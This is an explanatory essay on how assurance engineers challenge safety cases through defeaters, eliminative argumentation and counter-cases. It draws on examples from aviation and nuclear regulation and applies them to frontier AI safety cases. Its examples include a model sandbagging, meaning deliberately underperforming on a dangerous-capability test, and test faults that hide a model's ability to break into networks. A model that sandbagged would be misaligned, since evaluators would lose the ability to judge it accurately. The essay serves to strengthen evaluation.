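# Defeaters, eliminative argumentation and counter-cases in AI safety arguments

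## Safety cases and the bias of those who write them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write them, usually for a regulator, and since 2024 developers of advanced AI models have taken up the idea. The broader term assurance case covers the same kind of argument for any critical property, such as security. People who write a safety case know before they start what it has to conclude, which makes it easy to collect reasons for the conclusion and overlook reasons against it. Assurance engineers, who specialise in these arguments, have developed several methods that make the writer look for reasons against the conclusion.

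Safety cases developed in Britain, where nuclear licensing has required them since 1965. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates UK military aircraft, links their later spread to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Older rules specified the precautions firms had to take, and officials tended to write them after an accident. The 1974 Act set goals and let firms choose how to meet them, so firms had to explain why their methods were good enough. After an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and killed 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to a safety case requirement for offshore installations. The operator that creates the risk therefore also writes the safety case, which Cullen called the means by which it "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities".

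### The parts of a safety case

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into a claim that states the property in question, evidence about the system, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The explicit argument is new. Under DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, a developer meets 71 listed objectives for the most critical software, but the guidelines give no explicit reason why meeting them makes the software acceptable.

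In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give the example of a team that wants to rely on random testing and must show that its test process is sound. The team supports this claim with three subclaims, which are that the test oracle (the means of judging whether each test came out right) is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the software tested is the software in question. The claim could still fail for some other reason even if all three subclaims are true, so the team adds a side claim that these three conditions cover every threat to the soundness of the testing. The side claim makes the step deductive, meaning that if the subclaims and side claim are true, the claim must be too. Without it the step is inductive, meaning that the subclaims support the claim but don't guarantee it. Every chain of claims ends in evidence, which for the oracle is a record of how well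 it performed on the previous version of the system.

Two notations for drawing such arguments are widely used. The London firm Adelard developed Claims Argument Evidence (CAE), and the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A GSN diagram has a "goal" where CAE has a claim and a "strategy" where CAE has an argument. Otherwise the diagrams differ mainly in box shapes and arrow directions. Rushby sees a larger difference in emphasis, since CAE users explain at some length why each step holds, while GSN users rely on the diagram's structure to convey the main argument. He also complains that both notations leave parts of their meaning undefined, such as how to interpret an assumption.

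### Why the format invites confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret information in a way that confirms what one already believes. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a natural concern with assurance cases, because the people writing them are arguing in the system's favor. These writers start at the top of the diagram, with the statement that the system is safe, and look for support to put underneath it.

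The oracle shows how this goes wrong in a single step. Good performance on the previous version looks like decent support, and an author who wants the box filled will move on. A critic would ask how likely the same records would be if the oracle were *unsound* for the new version. Suppose the requirements have changed a little, and nobody knows whether the changes affect the oracle. Then the records are about as likely either way, and they are worth nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby express the point with a measure from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim. Write *p* for the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *q* for the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is then:

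$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

For example, if *p* and *q* are both 0.9, the measure is zero, but if *q* is 0.1, the measure is 0.8. A biased author estimates *p*, finds it high, and stops. The benefit of the measure comes from having to consider *q* at all. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into the formula, and think "low", "medium" and "high" will usually do.

Safety case writers also face pressure from their employers, who want approval. In a 2008 article summarised by the Military Aviation Authority, Tim Kelly of York described the "apologetic safety case", which is started after the design is final. An honest analysis might then force a redesign that nobody can afford, so the writer uses the available evidence to make the most favourable argument it will support, along the lines of "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Good external reviewers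 are a defence against this, but they are involved only occasionally, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, and mostly towards the end, when problems are most expensive to fix.

Specialists disagree about how serious the problem is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work on safety cases, reject several common criticisms of the practice but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, holds that researchers have shown that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. If he is right, remedies can at most reduce the bias.

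### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

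The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a record of what they already knew. Nearly all the errors that the Military Aviation Authority lists made the aircraft look safer than it was. The writers recorded that the zone where the fire started had fire detection and suppression, but it had neither. They wrote that the hot duct was in use only during engine start, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight. They estimated the chance of a fuel coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, although couplings were already leaking about 30 times a year in 1988.

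The paperwork did include the fatal hazard, the fire risk from the duct, as Hazard H73. The review's executive summary, which a training firm has reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, records that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It left H73 both open and unclassified. At the handover meetings the company gave the impression that it had finished the work properly, and deliberately did not disclose how much was still open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without reading the reports. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

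Some of this goes beyond confirmation bias, since withholding the number of open hazards is concealment and signing for a report without reading it is neglect. The episode is still a useful test for any proposed remedy, because a method that only lists doubts would have added little. The Nimrod engineers already had a list, and nobody held up the approval because of its open entries.

In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that safety cases tend to be self-fulfilling prophecies, arguing that a platform is safe when someone should be asking why its hazards might make it unsafe. He had seen GSN diagrams yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort. His review had recommended the name "Risk Cases" to remind writers that the job is managing risk, but the Military Aviation Authority's manual keeps the old name.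 In the same speech, he called safety cases "invaluable" and did not want to abolish them.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as probably the most high-profile critic of safety cases, and lists confirmation bias first among her objections. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) limits the term safety case to an argument for why a system is safe. Defining it this way builds in confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is.

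Her criticism extends to the assessors. Andrew Rae (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, summarised her view that a safety case leads the regulator into the same mindset as the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should play an adversarial role. An adversary starts from the hypothesis that the system is unsafe and tries to show that it is. As in the oracle example, an assessor who only checks whether the evidence fits the claim never asks whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well.

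Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, replied to Rae in the same thread by asking why, if the bias is such a big problem, it does not cripple the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf. He offered no data. One possible answer is that, in civil aviation software at least, those engineers work from objectives that somebody else wrote, which leaves an applicant less room to choose what counts as evidence.

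A fuller reply came from Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas for ten years and then helped to design Australia's offshore safety authority, so he was defending regimes he had helped to build. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014), he accepts that confirmation bias is an important problem. He says this is why the British and Australian regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge by a regulator, which he thinks Leveson neglects. He also disputes her statement that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, for which he found no source. But accident statistics don't settle the dispute in his favour either, because the British figures he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime began, and he concedes that it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented an accident.

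Wilkinson's answer depends on a good regulator. Kelly had already warned that a safety case regime needs people who can challenge an argument as well as people who can build one, and that organisations often overlook the challengers. Bloomfield and Rushby propose making the challenge part of the case. Its writers would search systematically for defeaters, meaning stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning, and record the search and its results in it, much as safety engineers already keep a hazard log. This answers the complaint that challenge comes too late, but only partly answers Leveson's, because the team seeking approval now also chooses which doubts to write down and may prefer the ones it can answer. Matthew Squair (2014), an engineer posting in the thread where Rae and Ladkin had argued, wanted routine "pitiless non-advocate reviews" and said he would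 have even more faith in a case that argued why the system is *unsafe*.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the interest in safety cases for these models from 2024. That year, the UK government's AI Security Institute adopted safety cases as a research agenda. Its researchers have since published sketches and templates, including one based on a model's inability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. The paper also reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

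The main reason given for using safety cases in AI was precedent. Two founding papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, cite the industries that already use them. Rushby's older reason for looking beyond checklists also applies to AI. A checklist records experience with earlier systems and may miss the hazards of a new kind of system, and frontier models have no long accident record to base a checklist on.

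Developers mainly want these cases to justify deploying a model. They usually argue that tests on the finished model found no dangerous capability, and they promise to keep monitoring it after release. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the assurance side, think this gives up most of what made the method worth borrowing. A traditional safety case begins with development and continues until the system is retired. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that not crashing in testing is only one part of the argument. Habli co-wrote the 2020 paper that dismissed, as a false premise, the complaint that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development, but judging by his later paper, that complaint is close to accurate for frontier AI.

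The argument "we looked and found nothing" is only as strong as the search, and here the people searching work for the company that wants to release the model. The alignment researcher Greenblatt has objected that AI safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and would rather see developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues see this as the old complaint about paper safety. Wilkinson could at least point to a regulator whose job was to challenge the document. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are company policies, which do not provide such a regulator, so the challenge has to come from elsewhere.

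Assurance engineering offers three methods for supplying it. In eliminative argumentation, the writer builds confidence in a claim by listing the reasons it could be false and eliminating them. In Assurance 2.0, the writer keeps the positive argument for safety, searches it for defeaters, and must refute, repair or knowingly accept each one found. In a counter-case, someone develops a separate argument that the system is unsafe or that its safety case does not justify the conclusion.

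## What a defeater is

All three methods depend on defeaters, which are stated reasons for doubt that may turn out to be true or false. For example, an engineer who writes "the test oracle may be wrong for the new version" has stated a defeater, even if the oracle is correct.

### From Toulmin to safety cases

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) traces the idea of a defeater to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin held that formal logic oversimplifies how people argue in practice. Logicians study deductive arguments, but most everyday arguments are defeasible, meaning that further information could overturn the conclusion. In an example adapted from Toulmin, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British citizen. This relies on the rule that people born in Bermuda are British citizens, which has exceptions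 that Toulmin called rebuttals. Until the arguer has ruled them out, the conclusion should be that Harry is presumably a British citizen.

The philosopher John Pollock later called such exceptions defeaters and distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater attacks the conclusion. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, he isn't British, even though he was born in Bermuda. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the premise to the conclusion. If Harry's parents were both foreigners with no legal settlement in Bermuda, his birth there did not make him British, but the conclusion could still be true because he may have become a citizen later.

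According to Jarzębowicz and Wardziński's *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments* (2015), Tim Kelly was the first to apply defeaters of this sort to assurance cases. His 2007 review process is part of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network. The reviewer first identifies the argument, then checks its structure, checks that the author has explained it fully enough, and finally tries to defeat it. The standard's example of undercutting is the argument that a driver doing 80 mph must be breaking the speed limit, which doesn't follow if the road is private. The argument doesn't mention private roads, so the reviewer has to know about them already.

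Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute took a third kind from the logician Henry Prakken, the undermining defeater, which attacks a premise. If Harry was actually born in London, the premise about his birthplace is false, although he may well be British.

### The three kinds applied to a failed test

Suppose a developer claims that an AI model cannot break into a company network on its own because it failed tests of that ability. This is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. Goodenough and colleagues define each kind of defeater by what it attacks and what follows if it is true.

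| Kind | What it attacks | What follows if it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The claim is false | An outside team got the model to break into a company network on its own |
| Undermining | The evidence | A premise is false, and the claim may be true or false | The grading software recorded successful break-ins as failures |
| Undercutting | The reasoning | The evidence does not establish the claim, which may be true or false | The testers withheld tools that a real attacker would give the model |

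The definition of a rebutting defeater is strict because it requires the claim to be false. If the model completed nine of the ten steps of an attack, that is a reason to suspect it could complete all ten, but it does not make the claim false. In their safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) define a rebutting defeater more loosely, as a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion, so completing nine steps might count.

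*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) illustrates undercutting with the example that passing the tests means the system works, unless the tests missed important conditions. In an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer wants the model to fail the tests. A crash in the test equipment usually shows up as a failed test in ordinary software testing, and somebody investigates, but in a test for a dangerous capability the same crash looks like the result the developer wants.

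Whether a defeater undermines or undercuts can depend on how the author words the evidence. For example, a model might sandbag, deliberately underperforming on a capability test. If the evidence reads "the model failed the test", sandbagging leaves it true but undercuts the inference that the model lacks the capability. If the evidence reads "the model did its best and failed", sandbagging undermines it by making it false.

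Jarzębowicz and Wardziński had similar trouble when they reviewed a draft safety case for an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs to a patient. They found 127 defeaters and tried to sort them with a five-type version of the scheme, but a situation in which a claim failed could count as evidence against the claim or as a gap in the reasoning behind it. The reviewer soon stopped using the types as a checklist because searching freely was more efficient. This was one review of one unfinished case, so it is weak evidence against using the types to search. Once a defeater has been found, its type still shows what needs repair. The developer can answer the faulty grading software by regrading, and the missing tools by retesting with them. If an outside team has made the model break in, the developer has to change the model or give up the claim.

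### Hazards, assumptions, limitations and uncertainty

A hazard is a danger in the system, whereas a defeater is a flaw in the argument about the system. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) write in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that a defeater is to an argument what a hazard is to a system. The Nimrod's hot duct was a hazard, and the engineers had listed it. The safety case wrongly stated that the zone around the duct had fire detection and suppression, and a reviewer who questioned that statement would have been raising an undermining defeater. Even a harmless system can have a safety case full of defeaters. A hazard can also be raised as a defeater, since, as Goodenough notes, the presence of a hazard would contradict a claim that the system is safe.

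An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving it. Every assumption has a matching defeater, which is that the assumption is false. "We assume that the model did its best" and "the model may not have done its best" concern the same fact, but the defeater leaves the author more work because it stays open until someone deals with it. In the 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues say that a claim asserted without justification becomes an assumption. The 2024 report requires a justification, but then counts the assumption as true. An author can therefore avoid a hard question by assuming an answer, and a reviewer does well to read each assumption as a defeater that nobody has investigated.

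A limitation becomes a defeater when the author attaches it to a step in the argument. A report on a model's tests may state that "our testers had limited time and did not try every prompting method". This is candid and may be important, but if the report later concludes that the model cannot do the task, a reader cannot tell whether the limitation affects that conclusion. A defeater would be "our testers stopped after two weeks, so their failure does not show that an attacker with six months would fail". The author then has to test for longer, argue that more time would not help, or weaken the claim.

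A defeater can be vague as long as it targets part of the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues let a reviewer attach a note such as "I think there is something wrong here" to any part of the argument, and the claim it affects then counts as unsupported until someone investigates. By this test, even a page of precise limitations is not a defeater if it isn't attached to any part of the argument.

Other limitations only define the scope of the claim. "We tested only the text version" casts doubt on a claim about the whole product, but not on a claim about the text version. Authors can avoid many defeaters by narrowing the claim in this way, but a claim narrowed too far is no longer useful. The GSN standard gives the example "The system is safe on Tuesdays".

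General uncertainty, such as "AI systems are poorly understood", is not a defeater, because it applies equally to every claim about every model and gives the author nothing specific to fix. Statistical uncertainty is more specific, but it isn't a defeater by itself either. If a model fails all 200 of 200 independent attempts, the usual 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1.5%. The 2021 templates treat this statistical doubt as part of the stated confidence in a claim, and use defeaters for other doubts, such as the possibility that an assumption is wrong. The bound can still lead to a defeater when someone connects it to a claim. For example, an attacker who can try a thousand times needs a success rate of only 0.1% to expect one success, so 200 failures do not show that this attacker would fail.

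### How Goal Structuring Notation marks a challenge

Version 3 of the GSN standard, published in 2021, added a "dialectic extension" for drawing challenges on the diagram. The author draws a dashed arrow with an open head from the challenge to its target, which may be any box or any arrow between boxes. The challenge is either a goal, meaning a counter-claim that needs its own support, or a "solution", the GSN term for an item of evidence. If the challenge succeeds, the author puts a cross over the target. Someone can then challenge the challenge, and if that succeeds, the author removes the cross from the target.

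In the network example, the doubt about missing tools belongs on the arrow that joins the test results to the claim, because the results are accurate. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that people can easily challenge valid evidence by mistake when the problem is how the argument uses it. If several goals jointly support another, nobody can challenge just one of the arrows, because the step depends on all of them together. The author has to add a strategy box that describes the step and challenge that box instead.

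The standard uses "rebut" and "undercut" inconsistently. In the part on review, the words have roughly Pollock's meanings. But in the guidance on the extension, a challenge "rebuts" if it is made with a goal and "undercuts" if it is made with evidence, whatever it targets. A log of the model breaking into a network would therefore "undercut" the claim that it cannot do so, although Goodenough and colleagues would call this rebutting. The working group admits the mismatch in two footnotes and promises to resolve it in the next version.

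Much of the extension depends on expert judgement, including how far the defeat of one part affects the rest. In one of the standard's examples, evidence defeats one of a goal's three supporting goals, and the experts decide that the main goal is still valid but has weaker support. In another, a challenge defeats the whole step from two supporting goals to the goal above, and the experts still count that goal as true, leaving its missing support for later repair. This is reasonable in a draft, since a claim can be true even when the argument for it is bad. But it also lets an author who is sure that the system is safe keep the claim after its argument has been defeated, much as the Nimrod engineers assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". The working group suggests that authors record their reasons for such decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that GSN has no separate status for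 a claim that is merely unsupported.

The experts also judge whether an answer to a challenge is good enough. In an example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), the claim is that a team has identified all threats to a system. A challenger objects that structured brainstorming is a poor way to find threats. The argument's author replies that standards recommend it, and the reply defeats the objection. The reply is weak because a recommended method can still miss threats, but the cross on the diagram looks the same for weak and strong answers.

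### Defeaters that nobody has thought of

Rushby's *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases* uses a puzzle from the theory of knowledge to explain why defeaters matter even to someone who correctly believes that a system is safe. Philosophers since Plato had described knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a similar example, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

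A developer can be in Alice's position. Suppose a model cannot break into a network, but it fails every test because a fault in the test software cuts its connection. The developer's claim that the model cannot break in is true, but the test results don't support it. If the developer runs the same tests on a more capable model next year, they will give the same reassuring result even if that model can break in.

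One response to the puzzle is that a belief is properly justified only if it has no undefeated defeaters. "The clock has stopped" would have defeated Alice's reason for her belief. The strict form of this requirement is that one must be so confident in the justification that no new information would change one's mind. Rushby's more realistic version requires that one cannot *imagine* any such information. Assurance 2.0 builds its standard of indefeasibility on this idea.

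Unfortunately, the realistic version depends on who is doing the imagining, and a team with little imagination will meet it easily. Goodenough and colleagues accept that no list of defeaters is ever complete. They write a defeasible step, from evidence *E* to claim *C*, as:

$$\text{if } E \text{ then (usually) } C \text{ unless } R, S, T, \ldots$$

The letters after "unless" are defeaters, and the dots stand for the ones nobody has listed. For example, a system's surroundings may change, or people may use it in ways nobody foresaw. The goal is only to identify as many defeaters as is "reasonable and practicable".

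Rushby proposes treating completeness as one more claim that needs evidence. A team that says it has found all the hazards can show which method it used, how diligently it applied the method and how well the method has worked in the past. This gives a reviewer something to check. But a method's past success is most informative about systems similar to those it has worked on, and these methods have little history with frontier AI.

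A reviewer can also search for defeaters for too long, because in theory they can always think of another undercutting defeater. The GSN standard advises some judgement, to avoid demanding a watertight proof that nobody can supply. For teams that want a definite stopping point, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests applying a fixed set of prompt words to every part of the argument and stopping once the set is finished. The group acknowledges that the claim to have done enough then depends on the set being complete.

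## Eliminative argumentation

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed eliminative argumentation for safety cases at the Software Engineering Institute, in work published between 2012 and 2015. Evidence in an eliminative argument counts only if it removes a stated doubt, whereas evidence in an ordinary safety case supports a claim directly. Even a successful test adds nothing to an eliminative argument if it removes no stated doubt.

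### From Bacon to safety cases

Eliminative argumentation is based on eliminative induction, which goes back to Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* of 1620. Graydon (2016) traces its history in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*. Bacon had little respect for induction that only lists positive instances. He thought someone studying heat should compare hot things, such as the sun's rays, with similar things that are not hot, and reject any explanation that doesn't fit both. A general rule gains support with each different circumstance in which it holds, but a single counterexample refutes it. Bacon never explained how to measure this support.

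In the 1970s, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed supporting a claim by ruling out other explanations. His example was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether bees came back to it. The bees might have been following a smell or a shape, so he varied those as well, which could rule them out in a way that repeating the original trial could not.

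Cohen graded a hypothesis by how far it gets through a fixed series of tests. Each field has its own series, which begins with the circumstance most likely to expose a false hypothesis. Every later test repeats all the earlier variations and adds a new one. A hypothesis that survives up to test *i* out of *n* has the grade *i*|*n*. Because the tests are ordered and cumulative, a hypothesis that passes test 4 always has more support than one that gets only as far as test 3. But the grades are only ranks, so they don't measure how much more. Cohen also held that intermediate grades from different fields cannot be compared, since they come from different tests.

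David Schum later applied Cohen's system to witnesses in court. A witness may be lying, may believe something their senses did not tell them, or may have seen badly. Schum counted the unanswered questions about each possibility and added the counts along the chain of reasoning. In the same works, however, he insisted that the grades were ranks and that combining them by algebra was meaningless. Graydon, a NASA researcher, thinks Schum meant the counts only as an illustration. Goodenough and his co-authors relied on Schum's summary of Cohen and used the count itself to measure confidence.

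### Building the argument for a lamp

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), draw the argument as a diagram called a confidence map. A lamp makes a simple example. The author starts with a claim in a plain rectangle, "The lamp will light when someone presses the switch", and asks what would make it false. Each answer is a rebutting defeater, which the author puts in an octagon and begins with "Unless":

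- Unless the bulb has failed.
- Unless the socket has no power.
- Unless the switch is faulty.

The author then writes out the inference rule from these doubts to the claim: "If the bulb, the socket and the switch all work, the lamp will light." An ordinary safety case diagram usually leaves this rule implicit in an arrow. Writing it out makes it easier to attack, and the author adds an undercutting defeater, "Unless the lamp can fail for some other reason", for example because of a broken cord.

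Next, the author looks for evidence against each rebutting defeater. An ordinary safety case could end the branch with that evidence. In eliminative argumentation, the author goes on to doubt the evidence, with an undermining defeater that begins with "But", and the inference from it, with another "Unless" defeater.

| Reason the lamp might not light | Evidence against it | Doubt about the evidence | Doubt about the inference |
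|---|---|---|---|
| Unless the bulb has failed | The bulb lit in another lamp this morning | But that was a different bulb. *Eliminated:* this bulb has the paint mark that the tester noted | Unless the bulb broke on the way back. *Open* |
| Unless the socket has no power | A phone charger worked in it an hour ago | But the charger was in a different socket. *Eliminated:* the room has only one | Unless the power fails before anyone uses the lamp. *Open* |
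| Unless the switch is faulty | A meter showed a complete circuit with the switch on | But the meter's probes were touching each other. *Eliminated:* the reading disappeared with the switch off | Unless the switch works only some of the time. *Eliminated:* it worked on 20 presses, some light, some hard and some slow |

The author could keep raising doubts, for example by asking whether somebody copied the paint mark onto another bulb. When the author decides that no further doubt is credible, they end the branch with a marker. In the 2013 paper the marker is a shaded circle. The team's 2015 report, as Graydon describes it, has two markers. "OK" on an inference rule means that the rule is true by definition, so nothing can undercut it. "Assumed OK" means that the author sees no point in raising another doubt, though a reviewer may disagree.

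Sometimes the evidence confirms the doubt. If the meter shows that the switch is broken, the author can replace the switch, restrict the claim to lamps with working switches, or show that the reading was wrong. Goodenough also allows the author to accept the result and have less confidence in the claim.

### The Baconian count

Goodenough and his co-authors express confidence as *i*|*n*, where *n* is the number of doubts the argument's author has identified and *i* is the number eliminated. They count only the doubts closest to the ends of the branches, because these replace the more general doubts above them. The lamp argument has seven: the six in the last two columns of the table and the doubt that the lamp may fail for some other reason. Four are eliminated, so confidence in the claim is 4|7, read as "four out of seven".

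A score of 4|7 means that the author has eliminated four of seven doubts, not that the lamp has a 57% chance of lighting. The score can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves one. A score of 0|7 would mean that the author had not eliminated any doubts yet, not that the lamp is broken.

Goodenough and colleagues explain why they prefer the count to a probability with a program made of four blocks of code. They consider only errors so severe that a block containing one fails every time it runs. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of such an error, the probability that the program has none is

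$$0.999^4 \approx 0.996$$

before anyone has tested it. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this to 0.999, which is hardly a change. The count of doubts about the blocks goes from 0|4 to 3|4. They think this gives a better picture of what the test achieved, and they have a point, since the 0.996 came from an assumption about blocks in general and not from looking at this program. But the count leaves out how unlikely the errors were in the first place, which a person deciding whether to run the program would want to know.

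The count also depends on how the author divides up the doubts. Suppose two other authors describe the same lamp with the same evidence. One splits "the switch works only some of the time" into three doubts, about light, hard and slow presses. The 20 presses eliminate all three, so 4|7 becomes 6|9. The other keeps the switch doubt as one and splits "the power fails before anyone uses the lamp" into a storm, a tripped breaker and an unpaid bill. All three are open, so 4|7 becomes 4|9.

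Goodenough and colleagues found the same effect in their program. It has two possible paths, and the test covered one, so an author who lists doubts by path gets 1|2 instead of 3|4. They warn readers not to compare such numbers and to look instead at the residual doubt, the number of doubts still open, which is one in both cases. This works in their example because the finer division adds only eliminated doubts, but it fails for the third author of the lamp argument, whose residual doubt rises from three to five. The list of open doubts is more useful to a reader than any number calculated from it.

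### Whether the list is complete

The argument for the method is that a team has good reason to believe a claim once it has listed the doubts about it and eliminated them. This holds only if the list is complete, each elimination is sound, and fewer remaining doubts justify more confidence.

Goodenough and colleagues point out that no safety case covers every possible doubt, and that their method only makes this visible. In their 2013 example of a device with a keypad, the map lists three causes of entry errors: pressing two keys at once, ambiguous markings, and a key that registers twice. A reviewer who knows of a fourth can see immediately that it is missing.

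This helps if the reviewer knows a fourth. Otherwise the author has to fall back on Rushby's proposal and argue that the search was good enough. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, concede that listing doubts doesn't cure confirmation bias by itself, because it only replaces the question of whether the subclaims support the claim with the question of whether anyone has missed a doubt. They suggest arguing that experienced people used a systematic method, and telling readers what doubt remains. But that argument is an ordinary positive one, and the author has the same motive to believe it as to believe that the system is safe.

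The count makes this worse because a shorter list of doubts can score better. An author who thinks of two doubts and eliminates both reaches 2|2, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence, while a more careful author who eliminates 18 out of 20 still has two doubts left. Duan and colleagues, whose proposal Graydon reviews, try to give credit for a longer search by treating 8|10 as more confidence than 4|5, but an author could get the same credit by splitting every doubt in two.

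### Whether each elimination is sound

In the count, a doubt is either eliminated or not, however strong or weak the evidence against it. For example, the author marked the doubt about the lamp switch as eliminated after 20 presses, but a switch that fails one press in fifty would still pass that test about two times in three.

The keypad example has a similar weakness. Experts reviewed the keypad and found no ambiguous markings. The map records the doubt that this review was deficient, and eliminates it with the claim that the reviewers followed accepted practices. The branch ends there, although reviewers can follow accepted practices and still miss something. The map does leave open whether the test users and the conditions of use were typical, and gives the claim a confidence of 4|6. But a reader has to go back to the map to see that one of the four eliminations is weaker than the others,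 because the score doesn't show it.

Once a doubt is eliminated, stronger evidence against it does not add confidence either. Goodenough and colleagues describe a doubt that 15,000 successful tests would eliminate, and say that 30,000 would not increase confidence further. This follows from their definition of confidence, but few engineers would find the two results equally convincing.

### Whether fewer doubts justify more confidence

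Graydon's main criticism is that Goodenough and colleagues borrowed Cohen's notation without the conditions that made it work. Cohen's tests were specific to one class of hypotheses, ordered by importance and cumulative, so a higher grade always meant more support. The defeaters in a confidence map have no such order. Goodenough and colleagues also add counts together, although Cohen's ranks cannot be added. For the four-block program, they add 3|4 for the doubts about the claim, 0|3 for the doubts about the evidence and 1|1 for the doubt about the inference to get 4|8.

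Graydon illustrates that doubts are unequal with the example of test results that support a claim about software. The engineers might have tested the wrong version, or random memory errors might have corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. The second doubt is extremely unlikely to be true, but eliminating it adds as much to the count of eliminated doubts as eliminating the first.

A less extreme example comes from a diagram in the 2015 report that Graydon reproduces. The aim is to show with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, which takes 4,603 random runs without a failure. The diagram divides these runs between two doubts, with 4,100 for one and 503 for the other. Completing either series alone eliminates one of the two doubts, but by the usual statistical formula, the longer series gives about 98% confidence and the shorter one about 40%.

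In 2012, Goodenough and his co-authors acknowledged that doubts differ in importance, said the count ought to reflect this, and promised to return to the problem. In a 2013 paper that Graydon quotes, they decided that weighting the doubts was not essential, because developers would leave out trivial ones, just as they leave extremely unlikely and minor hazards out of a safety case. This may deal with the corrupted report, but not with the divided test runs, where neither doubt is trivial. Graydon adds that two honest analysts can divide the same uncertainty differently, as the program example showed.

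Proponents could still argue that serious doubts are usually similar enough in importance to make the count useful. Graydon accepts that this might be true, but found no published study that tested it. He recommends giving the count a name other than "Baconian probability" and warning readers that nobody has validated it. The problem with the test runs doesn't depend on who points it out, but Graydon isn't a neutral critic. In 2011 he helped write a competing proposal, which also lists doubts and the reasons for accepting them but does not score them.

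Replacing the count with a probability would not obviously help. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve ways of calculating confidence other than the Baconian count. Most use Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of a claim from the probabilities of the things it depends on, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. Proponents of only two of the twelve had assessed them empirically. The rest mostly offered a worked example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to construct a similar example with an implausible answer for each technique, and succeeded for nine. Proponents of those nine need better evidence than a worked example, although, as Graydon and Holloway recognise, a single bad answer doesn't show that a technique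 is usually wrong.

These objections apply to the score, and an author can use the rest of the method without calculating one. BlackBerry QNX, which used eliminative induction for the 2018 certification of its operating system, describes the approach as "not quantitative".

### Keeping a doubt open until evidence arrives

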